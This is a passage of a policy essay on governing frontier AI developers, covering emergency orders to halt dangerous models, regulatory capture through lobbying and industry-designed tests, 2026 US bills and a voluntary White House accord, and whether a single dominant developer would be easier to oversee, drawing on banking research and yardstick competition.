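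| SAFE AI Act | Outline only | "Serious and immediate danger" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Risk of catastrophic harm |
| California proposal | Recommendation | An emergency |

### What an order cannot reach

No order can recall parameters that a developer has already published. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would also cover modified versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs, and it would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped them. But it would not stop a stranger who downloaded the model months earlier from running it on a private computer. Even a proprietary model may exist outside its developer's control, as Claude did on the Pentagon's networks.

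A foreign regulator can usually close only its own market. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's Chinese owners had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. After the order, anyone could still download DeepSeek's open-weight models and run them without the company.

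The June order applied worldwide because Anthropic is American. If Halvard were American too, European hospitals could lose its model because of a decision in Washington, and no European official could restore it. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

Courts can also suspend an order, and may be more willing to do so when users have no substitute. In September 2020 a federal judge in San Francisco blocked US restrictions on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, just before they took effect. She found little evidence that banning the app would address the government's security concerns, and noted that many Chinese Americans had no real alternative to it. Halvard's customers could similarly argue that they have no real alternative.

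Winning in court may not be enough either. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. TikTok went offline for less than a day. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement because he did not want to take a popular service away.

### Making orders usable and hard to abuse

A government can use a shutdown order more easily if it can exempt the people who would suffer most. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict a model only for certain people, purposes or means of access. But a partial order works only if the developer can tell its customers apart. Anthropic couldn't, so a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone. A law could require large developers to verify important customers in advance and keep a restricted version ready for them. In the earlier example,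 if exempting hospitals, banks and tax offices cut the cost of a shutdown from $2 billion to $100 million a day, the shutdown would need a 0.9% chance of preventing the disaster to be justified, down from 18%.

Developers and customers would also have to practise for a shutdown. Bureau of AI recommends that companies work out how to disable each important system, how long that takes and what else would stop working, and then run live drills where they can. A hospital that had spent a day each year running on Halvard's previous model would know which tasks it could still do. Officials would know too, so they would have less reason to believe an exaggerated warning of chaos.

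The best protection against arbitrary orders is probably to make them depend on how the model compares with what is already available. The scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting starts with such a comparison. It scores a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires, and how easily others could find it. These companies would benefit from a lenient scale, so government testers should set the thresholds. The comparison can also mislead. If five companies' models can all help with the same attack, each company can argue that its model adds nothing to the other four, even though the sensible response is to restrict all five.

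A comparison would also expose favouritism. Rozenshtein cited reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was already in a dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite, but a required written explanation of why they were restricting Fable and not GPT-5.5 would have let others judge. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that without clear rules companies would spend their time competing for political favours.

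Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models if the process is set out in law, transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". The FRONTIER Act would provide much of this process. The company could apply for a hearing within ten days, see the information the Secretary had relied on, and get a decision within another 30 days. The Secretary would have to prove the case, state the conditions for lifting the order, and notify Congress within three days. Lutnick's condition that Anthropic cooperate on protocols for future models would be hard to reconcile with these rules, because nobody could say when the company had met it.

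The bill is weaker on who reviews the order. The Secretary could overrule the Under Secretary, who is supposed to be the government's expert, and could choose the officer who conducts the hearing. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. The June order lasted only 18 days, so under the bill a similar order could end before any judge examined the facts. Allowing a judge to review the evidence within a week, in private if classified, would fix this without delaying the order.

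Section 8 would also be the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This should stop them from using export controls whenever the new procedure seemed inconvenient, though they might still do so by citing a different reason, such as foreign policy. It is unclear whether the rule would cover a request like the one to OpenAI.

None of these safeguards would force a frightened official to act. Under the bill, the Secretary "may" issue an order when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but does not have to. A licensed verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, and Congress could also require the Secretary to answer the referral in writing. The Secretary could still leave Halvard's model running, but would then have to put the reasons on record.

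## Can a leading developer shape the rules that bind it?

Most of the American powers to stop a dangerous model exist only in bills, and the companies those bills would bind can try to influence what Congress passes. Companies have a right to do this, and legislators would write worse rules if they never heard from the industry. The danger is regulatory capture, in which regulation favors the regulated industry's interests over the public's.

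### Stigler's theory

In his classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for its benefit. A government can subsidise an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and fix prices. In return, the industry offers politicians votes and money. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new major airline start since it was created in 1938.

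The public puts up with this because each person loses so little. Suppose a rule earns the AI industry an extra $600 million a year but costs 200 million customers $4 each, or $800 million in all, so that it does more harm than good. A customer who spends an hour writing to a legislator gives up more than $4 of time, while the industry could profitably spend hundreds of millions to keep the rule.

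Dominance makes the imbalance worse. If four companies split the $600 million equally, each gains $150 million. None of them would pay for a $200 million lobbying campaign alone, and each would hope the others paid. Companies can solve this problem through a trade association, but Halvard would not have this problem, because it would collect the whole gain and could pay for the campaign itself.

Stigler's theory that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit explains less than it seems to. In 1978 Congress deregulated the airlines although most of them objected, and it later abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had regulated them. An industry can control its regulator for decades and still lose the rules that protect it when enough politicians decide that those rules are indefensible.

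### Officials who need the company to explain itself

A developer can capture its regulators without campaign money if they rely on its expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, describes policymakers who know they understand little about the technology and turn to experts, many of whom work for the dominant technology companies. Suppose an official asks how long it takes to test whether a model can attack a power grid. Halvard, the leading developer and the only company that has run such a test, says ten days is enough. Halvard may be right, but the official has no one else to check with.

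An early picture of how this works in AI comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, who interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts mostly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. They named these channels of influence most often:

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
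|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (deciding which problems get attention) | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, for instance through research funding | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

These counts show what experts worried about in 2024, but they don't measure how much any channel changed a rule. The 17 people were chosen for their expertise, so their views can't be generalised.

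*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tested whether companies bury officials in technical material. It analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed federal rules and requests for information about AI, and found less evidence of this than regulatory capture would suggest. Comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length, and universities cited about eight times as much research. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at about three times the businesses' rate, so companies may leave some of the detailed argument to them.

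Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are not a means of information capture. That seems right, but the most valuable information about a frontier model is an unpublished test result, which nobody can cite. The study's business group also included companies of every kind, so its findings may not apply to a leading AI developer. Such a developer can also ask to meet an official it wants to persuade, instead of submitting a comment.

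### OpenAI's blueprint

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on frontier AI. It proposed that Congress adopt the main elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws, and that the federal law then replace state rules on the same risks. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would evaluate the most capable models before public release. Developers would also hire independent auditors every year, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

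This was more than the law required of OpenAI. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the blueprint provision by provision and found that much of its force depended on things that did not exist yet. The blueprint never defined "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability all relied on the term. There was also no agreed way to measure loss of control, or AI's progress in improving itself.

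The pre-release evaluation would be mandatory, but CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would still decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty, so the check would be weakest when the government was most overloaded. Khan suggested a limited extension of the deadline instead of automatic permission. She also acknowledged a real argument for OpenAI's design, that it keeps a single government office from deciding what a company may publish.

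Her most important point is about who designs the tests. Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop its methods with the companies and rely partly on their measurements. "A neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime," she wrote. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 70 on a test of hacking ability. If Halvard helps design the test and its model scores 68, the law can be enforced without requiring the extra safeguards from Halvard, and few voters would hear about the choice of test.

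Khan would let the companies contribute, since they employ most of the experts, but she would require published methods, independent validation and a public body with the final say. She also pointed out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could do the assessments without an industry of private auditors.

The blueprint, like the FRONTIER Act, could let state rules lapse years before the federal checks are ready. A company that wanted such a gap could sincerely support every part of the blueprint without pushing to speed up the slow parts.

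### What Congress took from it

Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill resembles the blueprint in some ways but is considerably stricter in others.

| Subject | OpenAI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Pre-empted where they cover the same frontier risks | Pre-empted for three years |
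| Outside check | Yearly audit by a third party that the developer hires | Continuous checks by a licensed verifier that the developer chooses |
| Power to halt a model | None for CAISI | Emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce |
| Federal testing centre | Permanent, well funded and central to the scheme | A new Under Secretary has the main role, with no money authorised |

The resemblance between the bill and OpenAI's blueprint is weak evidence that OpenAI influenced the bill. Obernolte and Trahan released an earlier draft in the same week as the blueprint, so they are unlikely to have copied it, and both documents drew on ideas already in state law. OpenAI also did not get the strong, well-funded testing centre it had asked for, and the bill contains an emergency power that was not in the blueprint. Pre-emption, the provision most useful to developers, was already a goal of leading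 Republicans.

### 29 September 2026

President Trump invited the heads of the leading AI companies to lunch on 29 September, and afterwards they signed a two-page voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI.

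*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator should each check that the controls work. An independent committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and make sure that the problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

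Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Rugaber and colleagues reported that the companies were already doing some of what it calls for, or had promised to. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), but officials cannot fine a company for breaking a voluntary promise.

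*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, though one that left questions open. Zuckerberg described it as a start, and the accord's text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. If Congress did so, it would begin with standards the companies had agreed among themselves, which could save years of work or make the companies' preferences the starting point for every later argument.

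On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass a binding alternative. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that his bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

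Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill gave the board and the department too much power, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and described AI as a race with China. He said Congress should not legislate hastily or behind closed doors, and that he was working with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar on his own bill about catastrophic risk.

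Cruz's complaint about haste was fair, since Warner's bill did not have a number yet. One senator's objection is also weak evidence of how the whole Senate would have voted. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, responded to the general case for waiting by asking whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves when that might lower their share price.

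The outcome suited companies that preferred promises to law, but there is no public evidence that any of them asked Cruz to object. The president and House Speaker Mike Johnson had their own reasons to resist regulation, so they probably needed little lobbying. In mid-September Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate", and warned that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

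### Lobbying and election money

AI developers spend little on lobbying compared with their revenue. According to federal disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million in 2025. OpenAI took in that much revenue every two hours. Meta spent about $26 million, but that covered all its interests, including social media and privacy.

Much larger sums have gone into elections. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who later signed the White House accord for OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

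Early primary results were mixed. In Illinois's Democratic primaries in March, Leading the Future backed two former members of Congress. Melissa Bean won, and Jesse Jackson Jr. lost. In North Carolina, Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly kept her party's nomination with help from a group linked to Public First Action. A few races can't show whether the money decided the outcomes, since such groups often back candidates who were likely to win anyway.

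The money has not produced a Congress that opposes regulation. After the November elections, Londono (2026) wrote with some alarm in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress wanted "heavy-handed" AI rules. Spending may still work by making individual legislators cautious, which election results would not show.

### Limits on the industry's influence

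When AI companies disagree, officials have a choice of advice. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. An official who had read only OpenAI's proposal might have thought such a power impractical. In September several chief executives seemed to agree that the industry needed regulation, but Gold and Wu (2026) found in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that they still differed over the details. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate Commerce Committee's talks, while Anthropic, like Democrats and safety groups, feared that the talks might let the industry police itself.

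Technology companies' increasingly urgent appeals for regulation also met "political intransigence" in Washington, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). If the companies controlled policy, those that asked for binding rules should have had more success. A sceptic would answer that a company risks little by asking for regulation that the president has promised to oppose. Continuing to support a particular bill once it has a chance of passing is a better test of sincerity.

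Voters are a further obstacle. Roll Call reported growing public scepticism about AI, and local opposition to data centres has come from both parties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, although many technology companies and investors had wanted the freeze.

States have passed AI laws anyway, though the industry appears to have weakened some of them. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed, and a year later he signed the milder SB 53. New York passed its RAISE Act but then cut the maximum fines by 90%.

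A dominant developer would face the same voters and states but fewer informed opponents. If Halvard told Congress that outside testing before release was impossible, no equally advanced competitor could reply that it already allowed such tests. Smaller companies could object, but Halvard would say they had never handled a model like its own.

### Telling capture from honest agreement

A company may support a rule to exclude competitors, or because it thinks the rule is good. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule is not necessarily a product of capture just because it matches one group's wishes. Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry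 acted to cause that shift.

One way to judge a developer's support for a rule is to check whether the rule burdens rivals more than the developer itself. Suppose compliance costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.05% of Halvard's $40 billion revenue, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. If Halvard lobbied to apply the rule to both, there would be reason to suspect its motives. Its support would be more credible if it backed a threshold that exempted the start-up. The FRONTIER Act does fairly well on this test, because its heaviest duties apply only to companies with billions of dollars in revenue and AI spending. In its blueprint, OpenAI promised to spare start-ups but didn't define the threshold, so we can't tell whether its proposal would pass.

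This test misses weak or absent rules, the kind of capture that the experts in the 2024 interviews feared most, because a voluntary accord or a decision not to legislate puts no burden on rivals. A more useful test for weak rules is whether they let an outsider do anything the company dislikes, such as see a record, publish a finding or delay a release. The White House accord gives outsiders no such power. Anthropic's proposal would give them that power over Anthropic itself, although a company confident of passing the tests might also expect them to slow its competitors.

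Accusations of regulatory capture can also serve an industry. The LessWrong forum post *reverse regulatory capture* describes companies that warn of capture in order to defeat regulation. The warning appeals most to people who already distrust big companies. If they conclude that every rule OpenAI supports is a trick, they may oppose the audits that would restrain it.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the events of 2026 don't prove capture. Companies got a voluntary accord and avoided a binding law, which is consistent with capture, but evidence that their efforts caused this result is missing. There is stronger evidence that they have shaped the options under discussion. Developers could have even more influence over the technical tests that a future law would rely on, because few outsiders could follow the debate about those tests.

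### The federal bills in December 2026

Congress has not passed any of the main proposals. Senate leaders were still negotiating in September, when Thune told reporters he did not know whether his bill with Klobuchar would gain traction. The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models. Hawley said this would formalize testing that the administration already did.

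| Proposal | Main idea | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers, incident reports and emergency orders | In committee; Trahan summarised a new version in November |
| Warner's bill | A safety board with access 45 days before release | Blocked in the Senate on 29 September |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Details unpublished in September | Under negotiation in September |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Testing by the Energy Department | Introduced |
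| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown orders by the Department of Homeland Security | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Emergency authority over dangerous models | Outline announced on 19 November |
| Bill to put CAISI into law | A permanent federal testing centre | Advanced by a House committee in June |

Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The next Congress may be keener to act, but Londono expects any bill to need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. He sees this as a chance for light regulation. This requirement also gives the companies leverage over a Congress that wants to restrain them, because a president who trusts them to police themselves is more likely to sign a bill they support.

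## Could one dominant developer be easier to oversee than several?

Dominance would weaken many of the checks on a developer, but it would also let regulators avoid some of the difficulties of overseeing several companies. People who favour a single leading developer can therefore make a serious case that it would be easier to oversee.

### The case for watching one company

Regulators would have only one company to watch. Suppose a government has 100 people who can examine a frontier model, about as many as are on the technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute. If there are five leading developers, it can assign 20 people to each. If Halvard, with its two-year lead, is the only one that matters, all 100 can study its models and spend years learning how its managers make decisions.

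Having fewer developers also means fewer chances of a disaster. If five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. Halvard alone would have to be almost five times as dangerous as each of the five to create the same risk.

A dominant developer can pay for compliance more easily than a smaller one can. Suppose that permanent inspectors, secure testing rooms and record-keeping cost a developer $500 million a year, whatever its size. That is 1.25% of Halvard's $40 billion revenue. If five companies split the same revenue equally, each would spend 6.25% of its revenue, and the industry would pay $2.5 billion a year in total.

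Halvard's future profits would also give it a reason to avoid a disaster. A start-up about to run out of money can gamble on an untested model, because its owners lose little more if the gamble fails. Economists make a similar argument about profitable banks.

Finally, Halvard could not argue that a rival would act first. If a regulator delays one of five close competitors by three months, that company will argue that it could lose its customers to the other four without anyone being safer, and it may be right. Halvard would still be 21 months ahead after a three-month delay.

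### Control through the chip supply

Concentration already gives governments a way to control AI, though mainly through the developers' suppliers. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that computing power is easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data, software or a finished model, but chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold.

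A few companies make the chips. According to figures that Sastry and colleagues cite, Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing the graphics chips that data centres use. In 2020, the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for making advanced chips for other firms. TSMC relied on machines that only the Dutch company ASML made. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so competitors cannot easily enter this business.

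Officials who can direct these few suppliers can reach every developer that depends on them. Sastry and colleagues suggested, among other possibilities, that cloud companies could report very large training runs to regulators. A cloud company could also require a developer to submit audit results before giving it the computing power for a large deployment.

Withholding chips might work well against a company that officials are afraid to shut down. If Halvard refused an inspection, the government could stop its deliveries of new chips. Hospitals would keep the model they already had, but Halvard would find it harder to build the next one. The pressure would take longer to work if Halvard had already filled its data centres, and the armed forces might object if they were waiting for the next model. Developers also need fewer chips each year to reach a given level of ability, although Sastry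 and colleagues expected the most capable models to keep needing large numbers of them.

However, the argument supports having few chip suppliers, which is compatible with having several developers. A government that controls chip deliveries can restrain five developers as well as one. Sastry and colleagues thought the small number of frontier developers made the industry easier to govern, but they were counting tens of organisations. They also warned that powerful companies might try to use government control of computing for their own ends. Halvard, for example, could lobby for a licensing system that kept chips from its competitors.

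### Evidence from banking

Countries differ widely in how concentrated their banking is, so economists have been able to test whether concentration makes an industry safer. NBER's *Bank Concentration and Crises* summarises two opposing views. Some analysts think large banks earn more, spread their risks better and are easier to monitor. Others think large banks take more risks because they expect a rescue, and are too complex to oversee well.

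The best-known evidence for concentration is *Bank concentration, competition, and crises* (2006), in which Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine found fewer crises in countries with more concentrated banking. Their companion chapter, *Bank Concentration and Fragility* (2007), gives further results and covers 69 countries and 47 systemic crises from 1980 to 1997. They counted a crisis as systemic if, for example, the government froze deposits, nationalised banks on a large scale or spent at least 2% of national output on rescues.

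Beck and colleagues measured concentration as the three largest banks' share of all bank assets, which averaged 72%. They used a logit regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no events, to estimate the chance that a crisis would begin in a given year. The model allowed for economic growth, inflation, interest rates and other influences. An increase in concentration of one standard deviation, or 21 percentage points, lowered the yearly chance of a crisis by about one percentage point. This was a large effect because the average chance was only 4%.

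A crisis can itself change how concentrated banking is, so the researchers repeated the analysis using concentration at the start of the period their data covered. The result held. But they also found more crises in countries that rejected more applications to open banks or restricted banks' activities more tightly. Their evidence therefore does not support protecting a leading company from new competitors.

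Beck and colleagues also tested whether easier supervision explained their result. If it did, concentration should have stopped predicting crises once they controlled for things that make supervision easier, such as a small number of banks or tight limits on what banks may do. Controlling for the number of banks weakened the link somewhat, but it recovered when they also controlled for the limits on activities. They concluded that they had no evidence for the supervision explanation, though they called their measures highly imperfect.

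The results gave more support to diversification as an explanation for the link between bank concentration and crises. The link disappeared after controlling for the size of the economy, and it weakened after controlling for the average size of banks. Big banks in big economies can presumably lend to many kinds of borrower, so one failing industry is less likely to ruin them.

This explanation makes the result harder to apply to AI. Lending to many businesses spreads a bank's risk, but a developer that supplies them all with one model may expose them to the same fault. The supervision argument might still be stronger for AI than for banking. The economists Mark Carey and René Stulz pointed out to Beck and colleagues that concentration may help most where supervisory skill is scarce, and there are few experts on frontier models.

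Later research has been less favourable to concentration. *Survival of the Biggest* (Baron, Schularick and Zimmermann, 2023) uses the accounts of more than 11,000 banks in 17 advanced economies since 1870. Crises were just as likely in countries where the five largest banks dominated, and the recessions that followed were deeper. By the third year of a crisis, output per person was about 5% below normal in countries where the five largest banks held at least half of all bank assets, and about 3% below normal elsewhere. Beck and colleagues had found no sign that crises cost more in concentrated systems, but they had far fewer years of data.

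The largest banks also took more risks before crises than smaller ones, even though supervisors had only a few large banks to watch. These banks could often count on a government rescue. Among banks on the verge of failure, governments saved 64% of those in the top five and 13% of those ranked sixth to twentieth. The economists calculated in their March 2026 presentation of the research that the two groups would have survived at about the same rate without these rescues.

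Baron and colleagues think Canada's reputation as a success for concentrated banking is exaggerated. Canada had far fewer bank failures than the United States during the Great Depression, but its banks suffered some of the worst losses and cuts in lending among the 17 countries at that time. Other researchers have attributed the banks' survival to implicit government guarantees and lenient regulators.

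*The concentration–stability controversy in banking*, by IJtsma, Spierdijk and Shaffer, found no economically significant effect of concentration on stability in 25 European Union countries from 1998 to 2014. The banking evidence as a whole doesn't show that concentration causes crises, but it gives very little support to the idea that a few big firms are easier to supervise. None of these studies tested what happens when a single firm has no close substitute.

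### Judging companies by one another

A regulator with only one company to watch has more time for it but no other company to compare it with. Shleifer (1985) explained the value of such comparisons in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, which is about local monopolies, such as water companies. If a regulator bases a monopoly's price on the monopoly's own costs, the company gains little by becoming more efficient. Shleifer proposed basing each company's price on the costs of other, identical companies instead.

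In a simple version with *n* companies, let *c*ⱼ be the cost of supplying one customer at company *j*. The regulator sets the price at company *i* as

*p*ᵢ = (sum of *c*ⱼ for all the other companies) / (*n* − 1).

A company that cuts its own cost by $1 keeps the whole dollar, because its price depends only on the other companies' costs. Shleifer showed that under his scheme every company would choose the level of cost-cutting that is best for society. He compared it to Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, which pays hospitals a set amount for each type of case, so a hospital that spends more bears the difference. If there is only one company, the regulator has no other companies' costs to use in setting its price.

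Shleifer's theory is about costs, but a regulator can use the same kind of comparison to check a company's excuses about safety. Suppose Halvard never pulled ahead and has two competitors of the same size, Ardley and Morrow. The law requires all three to test whether their models could help someone attack a power grid.

| Company | Spending on the tests | Length of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ardley | $190 million | 12 weeks |
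| Morrow | $210 million | 10 weeks |
| Halvard | $60 million | 3 weeks |

Halvard tells the regulator that a fuller test would take a year and cost $500 million. The other two companies spent an average of $200 million and took 11 weeks, so the excuse looks false. Halvard might reply that it released only half as many models. The regulator can adjust for that, since Shleifer's method also works when companies differ in ways outsiders can observe. Halving the benchmark gives $100 million, and Halvard still spent $40 million less than that.

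The comparison can also protect an honest company. If Ardley and Morrow had both tried to run a longer test and failed for the same technical reason, the regulator would have good reason to believe Halvard.

If Halvard were the only developer at the frontier, the regulator would know only that it had spent $60 million and that it considered more testing impractical. Officials could compare Halvard with its own past, but they would learn only whether it had changed. They could also estimate the cost of a fuller test themselves, if they had enough experts and access.

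Losing a competitor makes the benchmark worse by a larger amount when there are few companies to begin with. If each company's cost differs from the true cost of the work by a random amount, the typical error in the benchmark is proportional to 1/√(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of companies. The error grows by about 3.5% when an industry goes from 16 companies to 15, and by 41% when it goes from three to two.

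British law treats a regulator's loss of companies to compare as a reason to question a merger. Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, compares companies when it decides how much they may charge and what service they must provide. According to *Duty of CMA to refer mergers of relevant undertakers*, the official notes to the law, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must consider whether a merger between water companies would harm Ofwat's ability to make these comparisons. The CMA can still allow the merger if customers would gain more than they lost. When the company Pennon made such a merger, the CMA found that it was likely to make Ofwat's cost models less precise.

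### When comparisons fail

Companies can make the yardstick useless by agreeing to behave alike. If Ardley and Morrow also spent $60 million, Halvard's excuse would look reasonable. Chong and Huet (2006) modelled two identical companies that repeatedly face this temptation, and found that colluding is harder when the regulator rewards a company for telling the truth. An AI regulator could offer a lower penalty to the first developer that reveals an agreement to limit testing.

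A race could produce this result without any conspiracy, by pushing all three companies to skip the same tests. The regulator would then be comparing careless companies with one another. The voluntary accord of September 2026 also commits the leading developers to meet regularly and set standards. They might use the meetings to spread good methods, but they could also agree on a low standard that made none of them look bad.

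Even so, rivals help a regulator in two ways besides serving as a benchmark. They have a reason to look for one another's faults, as Amazon did before it told officials about a flaw in Anthropic's Fable 5. They can also take over the work of a company that the government punishes, as OpenAI did when it replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon. Halvard's regulator would have to find the faults itself and would have no replacement to offer Halvard's customers.

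### When the company and the state merge

A government might respond to a dominant developer by effectively merging with it. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note from Forethought, examines an extreme form of this, in which Western governments bring all efforts to build AGI into a single project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

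Forethought accepted that a single project would reduce racing between Western companies. The project would also have fewer security systems to defend and probably more money to defend them, though it might attract more serious attacks. But it could still race against China, which might speed up its own work in response. Halvard could use the same excuse by naming a Chinese company as the rival that would act first.

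The note is mainly concerned with the power a single project would hold. Fewer outsiders would have both the expertise to expose wrongdoing and a reason to do so, and the project would be under less pressure to sell its best models. The government would also be more closely involved, because senior officials could give their limited time to one project instead of dividing it among several.

Each side could then lose its independence from the other. Suppose Halvard runs the government's intelligence analysis and ministers help choose Halvard's managers. An inspector who reported a dangerous fault in Halvard's model would also be accusing the ministers, who might control the inspector's budget. Halvard would also be unable to refuse an improper order. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic could refuse to drop its limits on mass surveillance because it was a separate company with other customers.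 Courts, legislators and journalists could still object, but they would face an organisation with both the state's powers and the best AI.

Forethought considered ways to limit such a project. The project could share its models with many companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. It could publish its risk assessments, and the law could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But these limits would be policies, which officials could later reverse. A company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive, whatever the policy.

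The paper tentatively concluded that a single project would do more harm than good, though it called the question very unclear. That conclusion could change if, for example, governments could not protect several developers from theft, or regulation could not stop them from racing. People who think AI is more likely to escape human control than Forethought does may also give more weight to the dangers of a race. A later collection, Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), considers a project run jointly by several governments, which might at least have a reason to watch one another.

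Forethought's note is about a project that governments create, but a private company could become dominant and stay independent of the state. The risk of the two merging would be greatest if the government owned a share of Halvard, depended on it for defence and saw its lead as a national asset.

### When each side would be right

A single developer would be easier to oversee if the regulator didn't need competitors as a source of information. The regulator would need enough experts to judge Halvard's tests for itself, and a legal right to see models and records at any time, including those Halvard kept for its own use. It would also need penalties it could impose without cutting off hospitals or the armed forces, such as a halt to chip deliveries. Its leaders and budget would have to be independent of the departments that relied on Halvard. Under these conditions, concentrating scarce experts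 on one company could well help oversight more than having other companies to compare it with. The case for a single developer would be stronger still if the main dangers came from competitors racing each other and from theft.

Several developers would be easier to oversee than one if they were similar enough to compare and customers could switch between them. They would also have to remain rivals, so that each could gain by exposing another's faults. The regulator would still need to set a minimum safety standard, because otherwise competition could lead all of them to lower their standards. These conditions suit a weak regulator better, since competitors supply some of the knowledge and bargaining power it lacks.

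A government that expects one company to pull ahead would therefore have to strengthen its regulator early, while it can still hire experts from several companies and check each company's claims against the others'. It could also try to keep competitors close behind the leader. Forethought suggested requiring a leading developer to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell other developers the parameters of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. Such a rule would preserve some basis for comparison, but only if Halvard's competitors were still in business when it took effect.
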